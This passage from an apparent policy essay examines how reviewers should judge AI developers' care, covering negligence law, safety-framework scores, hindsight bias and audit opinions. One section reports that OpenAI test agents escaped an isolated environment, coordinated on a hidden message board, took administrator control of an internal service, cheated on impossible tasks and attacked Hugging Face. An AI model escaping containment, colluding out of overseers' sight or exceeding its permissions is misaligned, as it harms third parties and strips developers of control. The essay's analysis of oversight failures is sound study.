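Fifteen years later, Hand suggested a way to decide which precautions the law requires. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that would have kept it afloat.

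Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away ($P$), the gravity of the resulting injury ($L$) and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

$$B < PL.$$

The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. Hand left open whether custom should decide the matter at night.

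Suppose that a safeguard for an AI model costs $40 million and that the catastrophe it guards against would do $500 billion of damage. The safeguard's value depends on how much it lowers the probability of the catastrophe. A reduction of 0.05 percentage points prevents $250 million of expected harm, so the test requires the safeguard, but a reduction of 0.005 points prevents only $25 million, so the test doesn't require it. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.008 percentage points, or one chance in 12,500.

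Nobody can establish whether the true figure is above or below that point. The reduction is the product of several guesses, and modest disagreements about each one multiply. The figures here are invented:

| | Cautious expert | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable group tries to use the model | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that the model turns the group's failure into success | 5% | 2% |
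| Chance that the safeguard stops the group | 50% | 25% |
| Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |
| Expected harm prevented | $250 million | $25 million |

The two experts differ by at most a factor of 2.5 on each question, but their final answers differ by a factor of ten.

Hand came to share this doubt. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a case about a truck that skidded off an icy Vermont road, he wrote that statistics on probability are never available and that attempts to apply such a formula are "illusory". He thought the formula at most helps a judge see which factor decides the case. Richard Wright, a critic of the cost test, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned it during five decades as a federal judge, and says Hand never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent.

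The formula still has the limited use that Hand left it. In the example, a reviewer can learn something from novice trials and specialists' attempts about the second guess, how often the model makes the decisive difference, but almost nothing about the first. The reviewer can therefore calculate how high the second guess must be for the safeguard to be worth its cost. The threshold is 3.2% of attempts on the sceptic's other figures and 0.8% on the cautious expert's. If the evidence points above 3.2%, the safeguard is worth its cost on both experts' figures, and if it points below 0.8%, on neither. Between the two, the reviewer should admit that the cost test gives no answer.

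*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the threat of damages can't give a company enough reason to avoid a harm larger than it could ever pay for. A court would struggle to collect $500 billion, for example. A reviewer should still count the whole harm, including the part the company couldn't pay for.

### Why doctors get more deference

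American courts have traditionally treated doctors differently from tug owners. In malpractice cases, the profession's custom usually sets the standard of care, because judges and juries can't easily say what a competent surgeon should have done. An AI developer might ask to be judged by its industry's custom for the same reason.

The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, Barbara Helling's suit against her eye doctors. She first saw them in 1959, and for years they blamed her trouble on her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, and found that she had glaucoma and had already lost most of her field of vision. Both sides' experts testified that ophthalmologists didn't routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. Hunter (1974), writing for the Supreme Court of Washington State, quoted Hand on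 lagging professions and held the doctors negligent despite this custom, because the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap.

Justice Robert Utter agreed that Helling should win but found it illogical for judges with no medical training to call the doctors careless. He thought the court was coming close to strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without any finding of fault. The rule remained in force after Washington passed a statute on medical negligence, as *Gates v. Jensen* confirmed in 1979, but few courts in other states have followed it.

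The majority in *Helling* also never added up the cost of testing or considered whether it was justified. At a hypothetical $10 a test, finding one patient like Helling would cost about $250,000, plus the cost of follow-up tests for healthy people with high readings. That may well be a fair price for saving someone's sight.

*Helling* best suits cheap, well-known and reliable precautions against irreversible harm. Running a company's existing bioweapon filters on every platform where people can access the model comes close to fitting that description, and Anthropic failed to do this on its contractor platforms for almost a year. Tests for dangerous capabilities fit less well because their results are rarely definitive.

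The reasons for deferring to doctors also apply poorly to AI developers. Medical custom comes from a great many practitioners who see how their patients fare. Only about a dozen companies have written a safety framework, and none has yet learned from a catastrophe which precautions were too weak.

### Looking for a custom among AI developers

A reviewer who wants to know what AI developers usually do will find no uniform practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes twelve published policies that address similar topics, such as testing for severe risks, securing the model and limiting its use, but some of the policies differ substantially.

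Stelling and colleagues quantified the differences by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on each criterion. This combined score is 54% in their abstract but 51% in their results table.

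The combined score is the more useful one for judging care, because every provision in it comes from a framework that some company has already published, just as one shipping line was already supplying radios when the others were not. For example, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. OpenAI's framework included no such commitment, and a reviewer could fairly ask OpenAI why.

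However, copying rivals' best practices would not get a developer far in analysing and evaluating risk, the subject that matters most here. The combined score in this area, which includes setting thresholds and saying how much risk is tolerable, was only 28%. The whole group scored nothing on some points. For example, none of the twelve had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic has since given METR that freedom with narrow exceptions.

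The scores don't show that any of these companies was careless. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and they didn't assess how good the promised measures were. A developer that defined its threshold clearly but set it far too high could score well. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind an earlier round of the ratings, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

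Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study because its written commitments were more explicit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers a wider range of evidence, ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. A reviewer can't conclude that a developer has been careful enough because it ranks high in either one.

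### Published standards and the state of the art

Standards written by outsiders avoid some of these problems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common. Their main example is the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. But the framework mostly describes a process and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the developer with the 40% limit could comply. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require developers to document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them.

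A reviewer could also borrow the standards of older industries. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that frontier developers' safety frameworks fail even the basic ones. It notes that the law requires nuclear plant operators to understand their plants so deeply that a plant can often recover from several unprecedented failures. No AI developer understands its models that well, so a reviewer who adopted this benchmark would reject every release near a dangerous threshold. That may be right, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one.

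The EU Code of Practice expects signatories' frameworks to be "state of the art", by which it means the forefront of research, governance and technology. That can be well ahead of what developers generally accept as good practice. This standard is better than comparing developers with their peers, because an industry can't lower it by neglecting what researchers already know how to do. But somebody still has to decide where the forefront is, and the best available method may be too weak for the decision. The 2025 biology trial, for example, was probably state of the art but still too small to be conclusive.

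For most decisions, a reviewer can sensibly start with the best provision that any comparable developer has adopted and relevant methods from published research. The developer should explain each omission. The reviewer can then look for cheap precautions that every developer omits, as Hand would have, and apply the cost test only to expensive ones.

### Risk relative to competitors

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that several companies' frameworks allow them to lower their protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that an attacker could use the competitor's model instead, so lowering the protections adds little danger.

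The argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and both use the $40 million safeguard. Together, the safeguards cost $80 million and lower the probability of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, a reduction worth $250 million. If only one developer keeps its safeguard, nine in ten attackers switch to the other model. The remaining safeguard then lowers the probability by only 0.005 percentage points, a reduction worth $25 million, which is less than the safeguard's $40 million cost.

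The first developer to drop its safeguard would add $225 million of expected harm to save $40 million, so it would fail the cost test. After that, the second developer would add only $25 million of expected harm to save $40 million, so it would pass. Both models would end up unprotected, although the two safeguards together would have prevented about three times as much expected harm as they cost.

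GovAI warns that a single defector could cause a sudden drop of this kind. It also describes a slower "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed. If each new release is 10% riskier than the rival model used as its baseline, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though each company can truthfully say it added only a little.

Comparing a model's risk with a baseline is often sensible, as GovAI accepts. A model adds little danger if it provides only information that people could find in a library. The comparison becomes a problem when the baseline is another developer's poor safeguards. A reviewer can instead use a fixed baseline, for instance what an attacker could do before any model of this type was available. The reviewer can also ask what would happen if every comparable developer made the same argument, and should check whether the rival's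 model is as capable and as easy to misuse as the developer claims.

### Should a framework count against its author?

The developer's own framework is the most specific benchmark available, but courts are wary of judging a company by its internal rules. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle relied on the store's manual, which covered spills. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that the manual could show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires, and that holding it to them would discourage it from doing so.

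AI developers could make the same complaint, and there are signs that commitments do shrink. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of cyberattack skill. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but a lawyer worried about liability would have recommended removing them.

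A safety framework, however, is a public promise, unlike a shop manual. Governments and customers may have relied on it, and California's SB 53 already lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own framework. A framework is also good evidence of what the developer could foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a court may excuse a developer if a criminal's misuse of its model was unforeseeable. A developer that has published a threshold for that misuse can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

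A developer may also want to defend itself by showing that it did everything its framework promised. Giving it some credit for keeping its promises would encourage detailed ones. But as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts usually treat even compliance with government regulations as necessary but not sufficient. A document the developer wrote for itself deserves less weight than a regulation.

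A reviewer should therefore treat a serious breach of the framework as strong evidence of carelessness, but compliance as only weak evidence of care. To avoid rewarding companies that promise little, the reviewer can fill any gap or vague passage with the best provision a comparable developer has adopted. A company would then gain nothing by deleting its thresholds, because the reviewer would apply its rivals' thresholds instead. If a developer breaks a promise that goes well beyond what anyone else offers, the reviewer can ask whether the breach made harm more likely before criticising the developer.

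### Duties of care in statutes, bills and cases

Developers already owe the ordinary duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, it remains unclear what a court would expect of a frontier model's developer under that duty. Courts might also disagree about whether to blame a developer when a criminal misuses its model, as they do about gun manufacturers.

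Legislators have come close to setting a standard of care without enacting one. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't specify how careful a developer's framework must be. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version New York adopted follows California's disclosure approach.

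Other proposals treat AI as a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue in federal court over defective AI systems. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove its maker was careless.

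The court cases so far mostly concern chatbots and their users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with negligence and product liability claims against Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide. No court appears to have ruled on how carefully a developer must judge whether its model has crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute offers to state legislatures, would give courts more guidance. It would treat frontier developers as manufacturers under product liability law. A developer couldn't escape liability merely by following industry practice, a voluntary standard or the state of the art. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could understand and override it, how well the developer had protected it against misuse, and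 how the developer had tested it before release.

The bill lists what to test but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. It calls for testing "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", so judges would still have to decide what is reasonable. They would have better evidence, though, because developers would have to keep, for at least six years after release, records of their test results and of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If a developer couldn't produce the records, Tsalidis would let the court assume they were unfavourable.

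## Reviewing a decision after harm has occurred

People usually don't ask whether a developer was careful until something has gone wrong. By then they know the outcome, which can distort their judgment. Hindsight bias makes the harm seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, even to someone who accepts that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

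Suppose somebody uses Heron 3, the invented model, to make a pathogen that kills people. A reviewer who now thinks the novice trial obviously pointed to danger is showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who still considers 3% a fair estimate of the risk, but judges the decision more harshly because people died, is showing outcome bias.

### Experiments on hindsight

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group.

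Fischhoff found that students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% for students who were not told who won. In all 24 such comparisons he made, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Students who had to guess how uninformed students had answered gave estimates that were 8.7 points too high. A reviewer who asks what a developer's staff could have foreseen has much the same task.

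Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. A reviewer who knows about an attack may likewise single out as alarming a test result that looked unremarkable among dozens at the time.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was by Chen and colleagues (2021), who found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its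 result in almost the same words, so it may be the same experiment. Hundreds of other papers discuss hindsight bias, in fields from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so it is probably real, but its size clearly varies.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Some participants decided, as if at a public hearing, whether a city should pay for precautions against a river flood. Others acted as jurors after a flood and decided, from parallel evidence, whether the city had been negligent for not taking them. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precautions, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent. For another group of jurors, the judge warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. The instructions made no real difference, and 56% of that group found negligence.

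### Experiments on outcomes

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had students judge other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that should relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking more highly if the man survived. They understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so they could learn nothing more about how well the doctor had reasoned from the man's survival.

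The first of Baron and Hershey's five studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Part of the increase may be because the new participants saw each decision with only one ending. The original participants saw both, which probably helped them notice when they were rating the same decision differently. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave lower ratings to decisions that ended badly.

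Even experienced professionals judge the same decision more harshly when the harm is worse. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers made a second version of each case that differed only in the severity of the injury. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points.

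### What harm reveals about a decision

None of this means that a reviewer should ignore outcomes. Suppose that out of 1,000 release decisions, 200 are careless, and that harm follows 5% of the careless decisions and 1% of the careful ones. Then 10 careless decisions and 8 careful ones end in harm. If a reviewer knows only that a decision ended in harm, the probability that it was careless rises from 20% to

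$$\frac{10}{10 + 8} \approx 56\%.$$

Harm is a good reason to investigate a decision, but a poor reason to conclude that the developer was careless, because 8 of the 18 harmful decisions were careful. The probability that a harmful decision was careless also depends heavily on how much more often careless decisions lead to harm than careful ones do. If harm followed only 2% of careless decisions, its occurrence would raise the probability of carelessness to 33%.

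The more a reviewer knows about the decision, the less the outcome should count. Suppose the reviewer has read the developer's file and puts the chance of carelessness at 2%. Learning of the harm should then raise that estimate to only about 9%. If the file showed conclusively whether the developer had been careless, the harm would add no information, which is why Baron and Hershey could call their students' ratings biased.

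People can also give too little weight to an outcome. In *Judging Audit Quality in Light of Adverse Outcomes* (2008), Mark Peecher and David Piercey compared people's judgments of auditors with Bayes' rule. After a bad outcome, participants were too harsh when the correct probability of negligence was low, and too lenient when it was high. A general instruction to discount outcomes might therefore help some developers who deserve blame.

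### What a quiet deployment reveals

An uneventful release is weak evidence that the decision was sound. In the example, 982 of the 1,000 decisions cause no harm, and 190 of those are careless, so a release without harm lowers the probability of carelessness only from 20% to 19.3%. Even if each team were either always careless or always careful, it would take 38 harmless releases in a row to lower the probability that a team is careless to 5%.

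Quiet time is usually better evidence about the risk itself. If harm has the same probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the quiet record:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without an incident, the true rate could still be about $3/n$, or 3% for 100 trials. That rate produces three incidents on average in every $n$ trials, so a period without incidents can't rule out a few in the next period of the same length.

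METR relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's uneventful weeks in public use when it judged the model's risk to be very low. If each week counts as one trial, 12 weeks without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of 22% on the weekly chance of one. Counting conversations instead gives a much lower bound, about three in ten million per conversation after ten million conversations. But few of those conversations would have given the model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the number of relevant trials is far smaller. METR was right to rely on its own tests as well.

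The weeks without incident after Anthropic released the model are evidence about the risk, but a reviewer shouldn't use them to judge the decision to release it, which came first. The same applies when harm occurs. Every developer would learn something about attackers from the first serious attack using an AI model, but a reviewer shouldn't expect a developer to have known it the month before.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

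The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that describes several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the message board and moving around the internal network during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
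- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the stronger claim that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further still. But an earlier response wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, which happened even though OpenAI did respond on 5 July.

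The advice of 27 June looks terrible now. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote about Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". To judge the advice fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000, and a break-in that the pause would prevent costs $20 million. Pausing then makes sense if more than one such alert in 400 would otherwise lead to a break-in. That threshold is low enough that the on-call staff may well have been wrong even given what they knew at the time, but without the count of alerts this is a guess.

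A reviewer would also need to know what the on-call staff had been told about the events of May. If nobody had told them that agents had already reached the internet, their advice may have been reasonable, and the fault would lie in how OpenAI passed on warnings. OpenAI lends this reading some support by saying that as late as 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate the significance of the agents' messages to each other. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the LessWrong forum, criticizes the technical report for containing essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fault lay in the staff's advice or in how warnings were passed on.

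The decision to resume testing on 7 July is easier to criticise without hindsight. OpenAI already knew that its agents had found an unknown flaw in the software service and used it to take control. The agents then escaped through a second unknown flaw in the same service. OpenAI could not have been expected to know about the second flaw, but after the first it had good reason to expect another. A reviewer should ask what OpenAI checked in those two days and why it thought that was enough.

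OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible but not very impressive, because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also doesn't guarantee a pause, as the events of 27 June show. OpenAI has since changed its rule and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

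OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had focused much less on research workloads such as these tests. That matters more for judging the company's earlier care, because a reviewer can fairly ask whether it should have extended a safeguard it already had.

### What six days on site could establish

The six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research couldn't answer these questions, because its terms excluded most of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) addresses seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose 26 June as the start of the period, and nearly all the material the investigators read was from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the events of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

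Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack, although the agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat. This finding is indirectly relevant to OpenAI's earlier decisions because, if OpenAI knew before July that the test contained impossible tasks, it had more reason to expect cheating.

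The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data and couldn't search its infrastructure themselves. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for traces of the intrusion. They later received a larger set covering agents that had interacted with the message board, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Selecting transcripts for their connection to the attack was a sensible way to study it, but such a sample can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehaved without serious consequences. A reviewer would need that figure to judge how alarming the earlier warnings were.

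METR also acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "absolutely wild" and explained what had been surprising about it. Outcomes usually seem less surprising once people know them, so the investigator's surprise is some evidence that the full attack was hard to foresee. It is much weaker evidence that a smaller escape was hard to foresee, because agents had already reached the internet in May.

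METR acknowledges that a full investigation of this type of incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even a full investigation would concentrate on the models, their training and the developer's planned fixes. Reviewing the decisions of OpenAI's staff would require the alert logs, the messages that on-call staff exchanged in June and the names of those who knew what had happened in May. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can respond faster if a developer arranges their access before an incident. Early access would also help reduce hindsight bias, because an assessor already on site might have recorded an opinion of the June alert before anyone knew where it would lead.

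### Do the remedies work?

Telling people to disregard an outcome does very little, as the studies of Fischhoff's students and of Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors show. Making them write down reasons for the alternatives seems to work better. Hal Arkes and colleagues tried this with 194 neuropsychologists in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988). Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct showed less bias, though it did not disappear. A reviewer of the June alert could similarly be required to list the innocent explanations available that day before criticising anyone.

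Dated forecasts solve the narrower problem of people misremembering their predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A written forecast corrects this error, so the assessors of Heron 3 couldn't later claim to have been more worried than they were. But it doesn't stop a reviewer from deciding that a forecast of 3% was foolish because the event occurred. To judge whether the forecast was reasonable, the reviewer needs many forecasts from the same team. If the team has said "3%" a hundred times and three of the events have happened, its forecasts look well calibrated.

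The best-supported remedy is to keep reviewers unaware of the outcome. In most of these experiments, people who didn't know the outcome judged the same evidence differently from those who did. But blinding is hard to arrange after a famous incident, and being asked to review a decision suggests that it went wrong. Whoever prepares the file may also know the outcome and select documents that seem important because of it.

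To get around this, someone could disguise the June alert by changing its names and details, mix it with a dozen real alerts that came to nothing, and ask security engineers at other companies which tests they would have stopped. If most would have stopped OpenAI's test, that would be fairly strong evidence against the advice. The reviewers could then learn the outcome, revise their opinions, and explain what the outcome added. This step matters because an outcome can reveal something that is missing from the file.

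Reviewing some decisions that ended well has a different purpose, which is to find carelessness that caused no harm. In the earlier example, a reviewer who looked only at decisions that ended in harm would see just 10 of the 200 careless ones. A random sample of 50 decisions that ended well would contain about 10 more. The sample would also show whether the practice now being criticized was normal at the company. But sampling doesn't by itself make judgments fairer, because a reviewer who knows that a decision ended well may judge it too leniently.

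People most readily recommend reviewing only the decision process. *Trust the process not the product* (Colorado Division of Probation Services, 2019), for example, advises supervisors to consider what was known at the time before giving feedback on a decision. Judges partly justify the business judgment rule on similar grounds. However, Baron and Hershey's students were rating the quality of the doctor's thinking, and the outcome still affected their ratings. Asking only about the process therefore isn't enough if the reviewer knows the outcome. It would probably help to set the questions before the incident, or to have someone who doesn't know the outcome answer them, but nobody appears to have tested either approach on reviews of AI developers.

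## Writing the finding and deciding what follows

Most people will see only the sentence in which a reviewer announces the result. Suppose a reviewer has finished examining Heron 3, the invented model. Its developer decided that it had not crossed B-1, the biological weapons threshold, and released it with standard safeguards. Taken alone, the completed novice trial implied about a 6% chance that the model gave substantial help, slightly above the developer's 5% limit. But outside specialists never got a complete protocol out of the model. The reviewer could publish any of these findings:

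| Finding | What a reader may infer | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron 3 has not crossed B-1." | The reviewer weighed the evidence and reached the same answer | The developer argued its case badly |
| "A careful developer could have concluded that Heron 3 has not crossed B-1." | The answer is defensible | The reviewer would have decided otherwise |
| "The developer followed its framework in deciding that Heron 3 has not crossed B-1." | The developer took the steps it had promised | The framework is too lax, or the answer is wrong |
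| "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that Heron 3 has crossed B-1." | The reviewer found no sign of trouble | The reviewer hardly looked |

A reviewer who thought Heron 3 probably had crossed B-1 could still honestly publish the second or third sentence, and the developer's press office could describe either one as a pass.

### How sure the reviewer is

The first three findings are different claims. The fourth is much the same claim as the first, but rests on less work. Auditors call the stronger form reasonable assurance. They do enough work to be highly confident, though never certain, and state an opinion outright. For limited assurance they do less, often relying on questions and comparisons, and report only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a problem. A reviewer can give either kind of assurance on any of the first three claims. With limited assurance, for example,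 the reviewer could write that nothing suggested the developer had departed from its framework.

The value of "nothing came to our attention" depends on how likely the reviewer was to notice a problem. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has crossed its threshold, and that the review would detect a crossing with probability $d$ and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has crossed is

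$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}.$$

The chance falls only to 7.2% if the review would catch 30% of crossings, but to 1.1% if it would catch 90%. To get below the 4.8% limit worked out earlier, the review must catch more than 55%. Reviewers can seldom calculate $d$, but they can describe what they did so that other experts can guess at it.

### Qualified and adverse opinions

Auditors have standard ways to express dissatisfaction. A qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for" a problem that matters but is confined to one area. An adverse opinion means the problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading. If auditors can't get enough evidence to form a view, and any errors could affect the accounts as a whole, they disclaim an opinion.

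Heron 3's developer never explained why it accepted a 6% chance when its limit was 5%. A reviewer who thinks that explanation is essential should give an adverse opinion on the developer's reasoning. An opinion that the decision was reasonable except for this omission would undermine itself, because the omission concerns the main question. A missing date on one laboratory record would be a better subject for a qualification.

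Reviewers can also give separate opinions on the conclusion and the argument. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic in effect gave a clean opinion on the conclusion that the risk was very low, but something close to an adverse opinion on the evidence Anthropic offered for it. METR's severity grades don't translate directly into these opinions, because METR grades each flaw by its effect on the conclusion.

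A disclaimer can sound neutral, but a developer could get one by withholding its files. If the developer has the burden of showing that its model is below the threshold, the public should treat a disclaimer as a failure to meet that burden.

Outsiders will probably see few adverse opinions. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which can fix problems before the results come out. That is good for safety, but a decision that gets a clean report may have looked much worse a month earlier, so the reviewer should list what the developer changed.

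A fuller finding on Heron 3 might read: "We asked whether a careful developer could have decided that Heron 3 had not crossed B-1. We read the full record, interviewed all five assessors and reran a fifth of the tests, but did not see the specialists' conversations with the model. In our opinion the decision was reasonable, provided the specialists worked for the full ten days. This opinion lapses if Heron 3 gains new laboratory tools." This finding takes four sentences instead of one, but a reader can tell what question the reviewer asked and what could overturn the answer.

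### Depth of access and strictness

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to trust an audit:

- **AAL-1, limited:** A few weeks or months of work on one system, mostly through an API. The auditor takes most of what the company says at face value.
- **AAL-2, moderate:** Months of work with internal documents and staff interviews. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests.
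- **AAL-3, high:** Oversight lasting years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything.
- **AAL-4, very high:** Continuous checks meant to defeat determined deception, including tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. Two rival governments might want this level before trusting each other's companies.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level, AAL-1, was achievable immediately, and they counted METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest examples. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

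The levels measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead the auditor, by accident or on purpose. They don't set how wrong a judgment must be before the auditor rejects it. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for each level. At AAL-1, the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, they have reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, they can rule out large undisclosed training runs, and at AAL-4, they can confirm that the company obeyed limits on how it modified its models. The first conclusion is about danger and the rest are about facts or compliance, but none is about whether the company judged ambiguous evidence reasonably.

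Two AAL-3 auditors could read every file on Heron 3 and publish opposite conclusions if one reassessed the threshold from scratch and the other asked only whether the developer's answer was defensible. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. That list should also include the standard of review the auditor applied.

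*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers the narrower task of checking whether a company does what its framework promises. It leaves to a separate adequacy review whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to control the risk.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to grade compliance. In one, the reviewer marks each promise directly, as pass or fail or on a scale. This takes little effort, but they concede that the marks may be highly open to interpretation, so each reviewer will apply their own standard. In another, the company turns its promises into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can check off. For example, if the company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, one control might be that two named people monitor it.

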